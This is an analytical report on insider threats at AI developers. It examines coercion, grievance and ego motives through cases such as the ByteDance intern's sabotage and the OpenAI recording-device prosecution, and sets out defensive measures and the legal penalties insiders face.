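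If the account is accurate, the handlers picked these people because of where they worked, which suggests that staff without foreign backgrounds also need to worry.

### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. In early November 2026 the public learned that its married chief executive had had a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. She had become managing director of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) reports that US officials said the relationship was romantic and that the agency had reportedly recruited her. No court has tested the recruitment claim.

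Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it would investigate reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the "target of a foreign intelligence effort" (Scripps News, *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy*, 2026). The company announced his resignation the next day. When the inquiry began, Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised confidential information (Radar Digital, *Nvidia investigates suspected espionage against Jensen Huang*, 2026).

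The established facts are a relationship, an investigation and a resignation. Nothing made public shows that anyone blackmailed him or that he gave away a secret. An intelligence service could use such a relationship to collect gossip, win business for a friendly company or threaten the person later, but outsiders can't tell which, if any, was the plan.

An affair cannot be used for blackmail once it is public. However, the chief executive lost his job within a week of the story coming out. Another executive with a similar secret might decide that it is safer to keep quiet, and so remain open to blackmail.

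### What a background check misses

*AI Security Priorities* describes ordinary commercial checks as inadequate for this threat. They mostly cover a candidate's past, confirming a degree and some previous jobs and looking for a criminal record. An engineer with a spotless record and an elderly mother in Tehran would pass easily, and rightly, since having family there isn't misconduct. Her vulnerability depends on what the Iranian government chooses to do, possibly years after she was hired.

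*AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments and companies work together on vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, arguing that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle. The experts it consulted didn't place vetting among their top ten priorities, but they ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second. That order seems right for coercion. If a handler approaches someone at one developer under a false name, sharing the report lets other developers warn their own staff about him, which vetting can't do.

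### The cost of suspicion by nationality

A cruder defence is to keep people from certain countries away from sensitive work. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The order was an export control unrelated to coercion, but it suggests how disruptive restrictions based on nationality can be at a company like Anthropic.

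Singling out staff with ties to China is also a poor way to find an insider under pressure. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. At a developer with 5,000 employees, the same proportion would be 1,900 people. If exactly one of them were under pressure from Beijing, singling out the whole group would raise the chance of picking the right person from one in 5,000 to one in 1,900. It would also put 1,899 innocent people under suspicion and miss anyone outside the group who is vulnerable for other reasons, such as an American with gambling debts.

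The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, including at universities. In one of the serious cases, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or affiliations, with no allegation that the scientist had passed on a secret.

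Several of those prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted a University of Tennessee engineer in 2021 after a jury failed to agree, and prosecutors dropped their case against an MIT professor in January 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of all defendants, partly because some were abroad and out of reach.

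The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven its cases, but accepted that grouping them under that name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 US faculty members of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. They found that 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving may never go. But the group also analysed publication records and found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

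The Initiative was meant to keep knowledge from reaching China, but it may have helped push people with that knowledge to move there. It can't explain all of these moves, because the pandemic and generous Chinese job offers overlapped with it.

Employees' fear of being suspected can also make coercion harder for an AI developer to detect, because the target is the person best placed to reveal it. If she expects her manager to become suspicious of her when she mentions Chinese intelligence, she has a good reason to keep quiet, and the handler can plausibly tell her that nobody at the company will believe her.

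### Helping the person under pressure

The most obvious remedy is a confidential reporting channel of the kind Delaney and colleagues list, run by someone other than the employee's manager. An employee may fear that an FBI investigation would put her parents in more danger, so she should be able to report something as vague as an official's visit to them and get advice before deciding whether to involve the FBI.

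An employee who has been threatened also has to believe that she won't lose her job for reporting it. This matters most for staff on work visas. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. If she goes home, she will be living under the government that threatened her.

A developer could also offer amnesty to people who have already made a mistake, promising that anyone who reports a handler, a debt or a first improper favour before an investigation starts will keep their job and vested shares. Without the deadline, anyone caught stealing could claim that somebody forced them. Only prosecutors, not the company, can grant immunity from prosecution, and the legal defence of duress is narrow. American courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way out, so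 a threat to a brother's career wouldn't qualify.

Nobody appears to have tested whether an amnesty reduces espionage, but there is some indirect support for the idea. A few of the Project Slammer spies had wanted to stop but saw no way to come forward without a long sentence. Under US security clearance rules, taking steps to reduce vulnerability to duress counts in a person's favour. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the scheme has received well over a million reports. That is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe, though a pilot who strayed from his assigned altitude has much less to fear than a researcher already working for a foreign intelligence service.

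Family support is harder to provide. A developer can pay for lawyers, help parents apply for visas, let employees skip conferences in risky countries without explaining why, and give those who travel abroad a blank laptop and a number to call. But it can't free a detained relative, and moving a family out may be impossible if their government controls their passports. Applying for visas early would help, since an application draws less attention before a threat than after one.

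A developer can also make its employees unable to do what a blackmailer wants. Robberies of New York bus drivers fell sharply after the city introduced exact fares and locked cash boxes around 1970, because drivers no longer had money to hand over. If copying model weights requires approval from two other people, a threatened engineer can truthfully say she can't do it alone. A foreign intelligence service is more patient than a robber and might pressure all three people, or ask her for research secrets instead. The rule would also protect her only if the service knew about it before choosing a target, so the developer should publicize it.

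## Do ego and grievance drive insiders at AI developers?

An employee with a grievance may want the company to suffer and doesn't need an outside party to suggest harming it, whereas a threatened employee usually doesn't want to take part in the harm.

Ego, the E in MICE, can include a wish for recognition or revenge, a belief that one is cleverer than one's managers and that security rules are for less clever colleagues, or the thrill of having a secret. Among the recent American spies Herbig studied, recognition was fairly often a contributing motive but almost never the main one, so it seems mostly to strengthen other motives.

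### How a grievance becomes an act

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who felt the Bureau had overlooked his work, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He spent much of his career on analysis, budgets and computer systems, while field agents got the prestige. In 2003 the US Justice Department's inspector general attributed his spying to low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intellectual superiority, a fascination with espionage, money, and a belief that he could get away with it.

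Robert Hanssen's handlers gave him the admiration he didn't get at the FBI. They didn't know his name, but their letters praised his sense of humour and sharp mind. He wrote "I hate silence" in a March 2000 letter complaining that the Russians had gone quiet.

Someone who wants revenge can harm an employer without involving a foreign intelligence service. Davis Lu had worked as a software developer for an Ohio company since 2007. He began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio (*Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*). By August 2019 his code was crashing servers and stopping people from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. When it did so that September,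 thousands of his colleagues lost access.

Revenge seems to be much more common in sabotage than in theft. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, found that revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. CERT's later work on theft found open dissatisfaction in fewer than a quarter of cases.

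### What employees take when they leave

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) draws on 48 cases that American prosecutors had brought to court and that had enough public material to reconstruct. It sorts them into two types.

The "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. He (92 per cent of the thieves were men) spends months working on a product and comes to see it as his own. The company then refuses him a raise, a promotion or a move, so he finds another job and copies the work before leaving. More than a third of these people had no particular plan for what they took and wanted it just in case. Fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer, perhaps because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

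The "ambitious leader" recruits other people for a larger purpose, such as founding a competitor. One department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a rival, then submitted resignation letters for the whole group over a weekend. About half of the lead insiders had access to only part of what they wanted, so they needed accomplices or a new assignment to get the rest. Dividing up access therefore slows such a person down and forces him to ask colleagues for help, one of whom may report him.

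| | Entitled independents (27 cases) | Ambitious leaders (21 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% |
| Helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Planned it more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |

The evidence for entitlement is weaker than the name of the first type suggests. The second type, the ambitious leaders, were more likely to have helped build what they stole, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a sense of ownership set the first type apart. Moore and colleagues also count a signed intellectual-property agreement as evidence of entitlement. But such an agreement states that the work belongs to the company, so someone who signs one and steals anyway may feel entitled or may simply be dishonest. In 12 of the 21 cases involving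 ambitious leaders, the theft was meant to benefit a foreign company or government. Moore and colleagues attribute those cases to loyalty to a native country, which falls under ideology rather than ego in MICE.

The timing of the thefts is easier to establish than the motive. Across both types, 56 per cent stole something within a month of leaving, compared with 9 per cent across all the insider crimes in CERT's database. At the time of the theft, 65 per cent had already accepted another job or started a competing business. Some of this clustering could arise because employers look harder at people who are about to leave. Moore and colleagues warn against generalising confidently from their 48 cases, but a department deciding whose file transfers to check first could reasonably start with people who have just resigned.

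### Credit, computing power and closed teams

AI researchers have good reasons to feel that they own their work. Many trained in universities, where researchers get public credit for their discoveries. At a frontier developer, the same discovery may become a trade secret that the researcher can't publish, present or describe to a future employer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. A researcher who spends two years on a training method and then sees a rival lab publish it first loses public credit for the work, which a bonus doesn't replace.

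Credit is also hard to divide. Hundreds of people can contribute to one model, and the person who had the crucial idea may not be the one who presents it to the chief executive. If two researchers each believe they deserve most of the credit, any honest division will disappoint at least one of them.

Disputes over computing power can be worse because one team's gain is clearly another's loss. A researcher can't test an idea about large models without many chips, and a manager decides who gets them. If the manager gives them to another group, the researcher's project stops, that group gets the result, and the researcher resents a particular person in the same office.

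In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. One of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, saying that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI broke up the team the same month. Having lost an argument about resources, he criticised the company under his own name and joined a competitor, Anthropic, as aggrieved researchers usually can.

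### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI company is against a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance told its staff in November 2024 that the intern, angry about how his team allocated resources, had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs that June and July. It had dismissed him in August. A July 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 quotes the notice to staff.

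Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its official projects, according to TechNode (2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, an unusual step against an intern, according to Insurance Journal (2024). People at ByteDance told 凤凰网 that the company had first left the matter to his university and sued only after he publicly denied everything and blamed other interns.

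He now admits part of it. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg he had shut down another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers, and called this a vigilante act. In a podcast that October, he said that the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and that nothing had changed after team members complained to the person in charge. He said he had used a program written by GPT to stall the intern's jobs about five times in ten days, and that he had never been short of computing power himself.

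Former colleagues give a very different account in a document that 凤凰网科技 reported on 13 October 2026, and three of them put their names to it. They say the interference lasted four months and hit two projects, first a small one led by interns and then a video-generation model to which ByteDance was giving far more resources. They say the team spent weeks looking for faults in its hardware, data and code, and that he sat in on the meetings. By their account, somebody noticed altered code on one machine on 30 July 2024, and the login records led to him. They also accuse him of passing off an existing open-source model as his own project's work in an internal demonstration. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when the article appeared.

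The trial court ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what the company had asked for, and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. Reports based on the ruling say he also forfeits his wages, while he describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his wages plus some legal costs. ByteDance has appealed. According to DoNews (2026), he told the podcast that he accepts the award and should pay for his mistake, but that he is not the villain the rumours make him out to be. His paper on image generation won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, days after a court accepted the suit. Investors have since valued his start-up at $200 million.

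The motive depends on which account is true. ByteDance describes a grievance over resources. The accused insider says he was standing up for quieter colleagues after a manager failed to act, which is also a grievance, but a less selfish one. Former colleagues say the interference began on a project that used no more than 100 chips, before the team was competing for computing power on a large scale. If they are right, a dispute over resources is a poor explanation for why it began. Rivalry or vanity might explain it better, but nobody has proved either.

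### Is ego just a label added afterwards?

A sceptic could say that ego explains nothing because it can be made to fit any case. Almost anyone who breaks a serious rule expects to get away with it, and an investigator can always call that arrogance. The investigator can also say that an insider who asked for money wanted status, or that one who refused it wanted to feel superior.

Two criminal cases support the sceptic. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer with the Chinese start-up of economic espionage and trade-secret theft (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (ChinaTechNews, *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*,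 2026). The theft verdict stands, but even after a full trial the jury and the judge disagreed about why he stole the secrets.

In the second case, a Beijing engineer who worked on AI-made short dramas logged into an old server cluster in September 2024 and deleted the files of his company's AI games department. He received five years and ten months in prison, and the sentence became final in June 2026. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports no motive. The engineer had looked for his own department's folder first, which is a reason to doubt that he acted out of a feud between the departments.

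Researchers could answer the sceptic better by dropping the label and recording events that colleagues could see before a theft, such as a refused promotion, a dispute over authorship, a cancelled project or a sudden burst of copying. These events have dates, and researchers could compare how common they are among thieves and among everyone else.

Grievances are also common among other employees, and TechTarget cautions that showing some warning signs doesn't make someone a malicious insider. Personality is even less useful for identifying insiders, because a company that hires people who expect to change the world will employ many who think highly of themselves.

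Resignation is a more manageable marker. If a tenth of a developer's 5,000 staff leave each year, about ten people leave each week. A small team could review what each of them copied over the previous two or three months. No manager would have to decide who seems bitter, because everyone who leaves would get the same check.

### Can an employer defuse a grievance?

One of the better pieces of evidence is a study of factory workers published in 1990 by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg. He compared three plants belonging to one American manufacturer, which cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of them. At one of these two, managers spent about 90 minutes explaining the reasons, apologised and took questions. At the other, they announced the cut briefly and explained very little. Theft rose at both, but considerably more where staff got the poor explanation, and fell again when normal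 pay returned. The workers stole tools and supplies rather than training code, but Greenberg had a comparison group, which the studies of spies lack.

CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern among organisations, with insider misbehaviour less common where staff feel that the organisation supports them. That is only a correlation, and an employer may well become less pleasant to work for after a theft.

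The easiest way for an AI developer to reduce grievances is to explain its decisions about computing power. A manager who turns down a request could give the reason in writing, say when the researcher can ask again, and name someone else who can review the decision. If the ByteDance intern's account is right, his team also needed somebody to deal with a colleague who was stopping other people's computing jobs. Better still, the company could have set up its cluster so that no intern could stop another's job.

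Giving fair credit is harder, but a company can keep an internal record of who contributed what, put researchers' names on secret papers, and let them publish once a method is no longer sensitive. Moore and colleagues warn that praise can backfire, and mention a high-risk employee whose sense of entitlement grew after being told he had saved the company millions of dollars. One anecdote is a poor reason to stop thanking people, but it may be a reason to praise the team along with its top performer.

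Dismissal needs the most care, because a clumsy one creates a grievance in someone who still remembers the secrets after losing access to them. In 1983 the CIA dismissed a trainee it was preparing for a posting in Moscow, after polygraph tests brought up drug use and petty theft. He later admitted to the agency that he had stood near a Soviet consulate in Washington and thought about going in. US officials concluded that he had given the KGB details of the CIA's operations in Moscow. He denied this, and fled to the Soviet Union in 1985.

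Removing access is still necessary, and telling staff to stop using a system does not remove it. The Beijing company had told the engineer's whole department to stop using the old cluster, and every member had replied "received", but his old password still worked. His deletion command ran for more than 17 hours before anyone stopped it and affected about 89 terabytes of data.

Disabling Lu's account set off his kill switch, which shows the risk of cutting off access carelessly. Before a developer cuts off an engineer who runs training systems, a colleague should find out which automated jobs depend on that engineer's account and check any recent changes to them. The company could do this for everyone who leaves, so that the check doesn't seem like an accusation. It could also give each person a short written list of what they may keep, such as published papers and open-source code. The list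 might stop someone who honestly thinks the code is theirs, but not someone determined to steal, since 41 per cent of the entitled independents had signed an agreement about who owned their work and took it anyway.

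## What does the OpenAI recording-device case reveal about motive?

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty, and any motive is hypothetical unless prosecutors prove that he made the recordings. But both sides have revealed a good deal about his life while arguing over bail, so we can check how well each motive in MICE fits the public evidence.

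### The charge

The engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room he wasn't authorised to enter, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). Company leaders used the room to meet government officials and other executives, and to discuss unpublished research and strategy. The device was found on 30 September, after several days in the room. Some later reports say he planted it on 5 October, which is after it was found. That date may come from camera footage of him looking behind the television after the discovery.

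The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A magistrate judge refused him bail on 19 October, but on 24 November ordered his release on a $1 million bond. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

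His job is evidence of opportunity because it gave him access to the building. Many colleagues had the same access, and it doesn't explain why any of them would want to record an executive meeting.

### Money: the shares and the job

Prosecutors say an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested, and meanwhile looked into other jobs in the kingdom.

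The remark about shares is evidence of a financial motive only for staying at OpenAI. If anything, the shares gave him a reason not to risk his job.

The job is a more plausible reason to make recordings, because a recruit who knows a competitor's plans may be worth more to a new employer. In an October filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors raised a similar motive, saying his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

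The royal was already trying to hire him, so he may not have needed to bring anything to get the job. The reported messages are evidence of contact and of a possible reward, but none of them makes the job conditional on information from OpenAI or connects it to the recordings.

His lawyers said almost all his assets were in a US investment account worth about $1 million. That is less than OpenAI's average stock pay for a single year, so he, like many other OpenAI employees, may have had much richer colleagues.

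### Ideology: an appeal to national need

In May 2026 the royal wrote to the engineer that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. The engineer allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

This is the closest thing to evidence of an ideological motive. He may have meant it sincerely, but someone hoping for a job would be unlikely to contradict a royal who had just complimented him. The message also encouraged him to work in Saudi Arabia, which is legal, and didn't mention taking anything from OpenAI.

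Suppose an investigator assumes that he made the recordings, and at first thinks it equally likely that he did so for Saudi Arabia or for his own career. Suppose also that he would have had a 60 per cent chance of sending such a reply in the first case and a 50 per cent chance in the second. (All these figures are invented.) The reply should raise the investigator's estimate that he was acting for Saudi Arabia from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, because 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55. The increase is small because the reply is almost as likely under one explanation as under the other.

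Prosecutors also say he was in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications and technology ministry, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Without knowing what they discussed, an outsider can't infer a motive from the alleged contact.

The Saudi payments to Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter make it reasonable for investigators to ask whether Saudi Arabia was involved here. But they are evidence only of what the Saudi state has been willing to do, not of anything about this engineer.

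### Coercion: Saudi help after the arrest

Nobody has alleged that anyone coerced the engineer. In October, prosecutors left open two motives, self-enrichment and helping a foreign government. The royal's reported messages contain flattery but no threats.

The Saudi state did take a strong interest in him after his arrest. Its consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail. The judge asked whether the offer would hold if bail were set at $10 million, and said it seemed "like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought one-way business-class tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son. They left the country the day after his arrest.

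This is good evidence of Saudi support, but all of that support came after the alleged recording. A government might act this way to rescue an agent, to bring home an AI specialist it had been trying to hire, or to help a citizen in trouble.

An earlier case shows why the offer is weak evidence of spying. In 2016 the Saudi consulate put up $100,000 in bail for a student in Portland, Oregon, whom prosecutors accused of killing a teenage girl in a hit-and-run. Nobody suggested that he was a spy. He cut off his ankle monitor and disappeared about two weeks before his trial, and Saudi officials later said he was back in the kingdom. A judge could reasonably worry that a defendant offered Saudi bail money might flee, without believing that he worked for the Saudis.

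The Saudi government could gain leverage over the engineer in future because his wife and son are in Saudi Arabia. Their presence there can't explain recordings from September, when both were still in the United States.

### Ego: a possible wish for status

The evidence for ego is the weakest. Most engineers would enjoy hearing from a royal that their country needed them. He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a prince among its other partners, though nobody has accused the prince of anything. An investigator could speculate from this that he felt he belonged in the executive conference room and resented being left out.

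There is no public evidence that he felt that way. Reports don't describe a refused promotion, a dispute over credit or boasting to friends, so the sceptic's objection to ego as a motive applies here.

### The defence's account

The engineer's lawyers describe a man with a settled life in the United States. He had lived there for 15 years, studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. He had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

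He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors said this meant he had been "mere days" from absconding. His lawyers said that he and his wife planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there after the birth of their son, and that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the date on which prosecutors allege he installed the device.

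The early booking makes it less likely that he was fleeing because the device had been discovered, but it doesn't rule out a planned departure. If he installed the device around 25 September, the lawyers' account puts the booking before about 11 September. But prosecutors now say they have recordings from throughout September, so some of the alleged recording could have happened before the booking.

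The citizenship interview complicates both sides' accounts. It would have fallen during the two months he supposedly planned to spend in Saudi Arabia, so he would have had to fly back or ask to reschedule. But someone planning to leave the United States for good would have had little reason to seek citizenship. Neither point does much to explain why he might have recorded his employer.

### The recordings on his computer

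In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, and none to support speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had finished. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Many included discussions of what "may be trade secrets".

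Both sides could be right. A recording can contain a trade secret without showing that the person who made it gave it to anybody or planned to. Sending a file to a Saudi official or a prospective employer would be much stronger evidence of motive, but the charge doesn't accuse him of passing the recordings to anyone.

The recordings matter more for deciding what he did. Someone who records their own meetings may just want notes. Prosecutors say the evidence strongly suggests that he recorded many meetings he neither attended nor had permission to attend, which would be much harder to explain innocently. Focal News also reports that prosecutors found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content. At least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government.

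If he did sort the transcripts, he probably wanted to use the information, so the thrill of secretly listening would not be enough to explain the recordings. But an investor, a rival company and a foreign ministry could all use a searchable record of OpenAI's executive meetings. The recording of foreign officials could interest another government, but a device left running in that room might have picked them up by chance.

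Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). That would suggest he was collecting more than conversations, but it wouldn't identify a buyer or show that he had one in mind. Some of the departing employees Moore and colleagues studied took files just in case.

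### "No spy story"

At the hearing on 24 November, the judge said the government's case, which was limited to intercepting conversations, didn't justify keeping the engineer in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer in OpenAI case* (2026).

When the judge said "right now", he was describing the evidence before him. He didn't rule out a connection between the engineer and Saudi intelligence, and he hadn't found in October that the engineer was a spy. Both rulings mainly concerned whether the engineer would come back for his trial.

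The November order required the engineer to put up $500,000 himself and three long-standing friends to guarantee the rest. He also had to stay at home in Northern California and wear an ankle monitor. The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, arguing that he had as little reason to stay in the country as when the judge first detained him. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer said he was complying with all his release conditions.

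Some officials went further than the charge when they announced the arrest. The US attorney in San Francisco called the case a matter of national security and spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology". The director of national intelligence said it showed why winning the race to superintelligence was a national security matter. These officials may know things that prosecutors haven't made public, but their statements aren't evidence of what the engineer wanted.

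### Why prosecutors don't need a motive

US law makes it easier to prosecute secret recording than spying because prosecutors don't have to show what the recording was for. Under the federal wiretap statute, the defendant must have meant to intercept the conversation. An employee who recorded executives for money, for his country or out of curiosity could be guilty of the same offence.

Other charges would require more evidence about his purpose or his relationship with a foreign state. Prosecutors would have to show that he meant to benefit someone other than the secret's owner to prove trade-secret theft, and that he had agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control to prove he acted as an unregistered foreign agent. Economic espionage requires the defendant to know or intend that the crime will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and the espionage counts against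 the former Google engineer failed on that point.

Prosecutors in the OpenAI case said in October that further serious charges might follow. For now, a financial or career motive seems slightly easier to support than the others, because the defendant had a real job prospect and had reportedly discussed when he might leave. This inference is weak because it relies on selected messages that prosecutors used to argue against bail. Loyalty to Saudi Arabia is also possible, and he could have had both motives, since many of the spies in Herbig's study had more than one.

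OpenAI could have protected the conference room without knowing anyone's motives, by locking it to unauthorised staff and regularly checking it for devices.

Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. If the wiretap charge is still the only one, the jury could convict or acquit the defendant without deciding why anyone would have made the recordings.

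## What punishment does an insider face, and how likely is it?

An insider who gets caught usually loses their job first, whatever the motive. The company may then sue, and prosecutors may bring charges, but both take much longer and require proof. The secret-recording charge in the OpenAI case is unusual, because most criminal cases against technology company insiders are about stolen files.

### Losing the job

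A company can dismiss someone the same day without convincing a court, and the employee normally forfeits any unvested shares. The damage to their reputation is harder to predict. OpenAI dismissed a researcher in 2024 over an alleged leak. He believes the dismissal was politically motivated, according to Cyber Daily, while OpenAI denies that the concerns he had raised led to it. He then started an investment fund that soon managed more than $1 billion. Investors also backed the former ByteDance intern after the company publicly accused him of sabotage.

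No court has convicted either man of a crime, so investors may have believed their accounts. A proven theft of model weights would be much harder to explain to a new employer. Even so, AI skills are scarce enough that some people will overlook that a candidate left their last job on bad terms.

### Lawsuits

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in US federal court over a stolen trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights could easily qualify, and so could an unpublished training method. But if a company lets all its staff read its research notes, the defendant can argue that it didn't take reasonable steps to protect them.

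The company has to show that the employee more likely than not took, used or disclosed the secret improperly. A judge can order the employee to return the files, compensate the company for its losses and hand over any profit they made from the secret. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can award up to twice those damages on top, so a theft that cost the company $5 million could lead to a $15 million judgment. A judge can't stop someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

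Civil claims can hurt a rich insider more than prison. Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars and received about $120 million from the company. He left in 2016 to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. In 2020, Google won $179 million from him in arbitration over unfair competition and broken contracts, and he filed for bankruptcy. He also pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

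A contractor with $20,000 in savings has much less to fear from a $15 million judgment, because the company could never collect most of it.

### Stealing for a company or for a government

The main criminal law on trade secrets is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which distinguishes ordinary commercial theft from theft that benefits a foreign state. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for each count.

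| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Intended benefit | The thief meant someone other than the owner to gain economically | The thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief meant or knew that the theft would injure the owner | Prosecutors don't have to prove this |

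For either offence, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission. They don't have to show that anyone else received it, and a failed attempt carries the same maximum penalty.

The commercial offence is awkward to apply to an employee who publishes model weights out of conviction. The employee could say they wanted to prevent a monopoly and didn't mean anyone to profit. Prosecutors could answer that giving away a valuable model obviously benefits the people who use it, and that the employee knew this. It is hard to predict whether a jury would agree.

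### Does hacking law cover tampering with a model?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database, whatever his reason for using it.

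After that ruling, a researcher who copies weights they use every day probably doesn't break this part of the Act, even if they plan to sell the weights. A colleague who gets into a restricted folder to copy the same weights probably does. Restricting access therefore gives prosecutors another possible charge, as well as making theft harder. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put a folder off limits or a technical barrier is needed.

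Another part of the Act covers sabotage. Anyone who sends code or commands to a computer and intentionally causes damage without authorisation faces up to 10 years in prison in serious cases. Prosecutors used this part against Davis Lu, the software developer whose "kill switch" locked out his colleagues in Ohio, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's backups, rejecting his argument that deleting files was part of his job.

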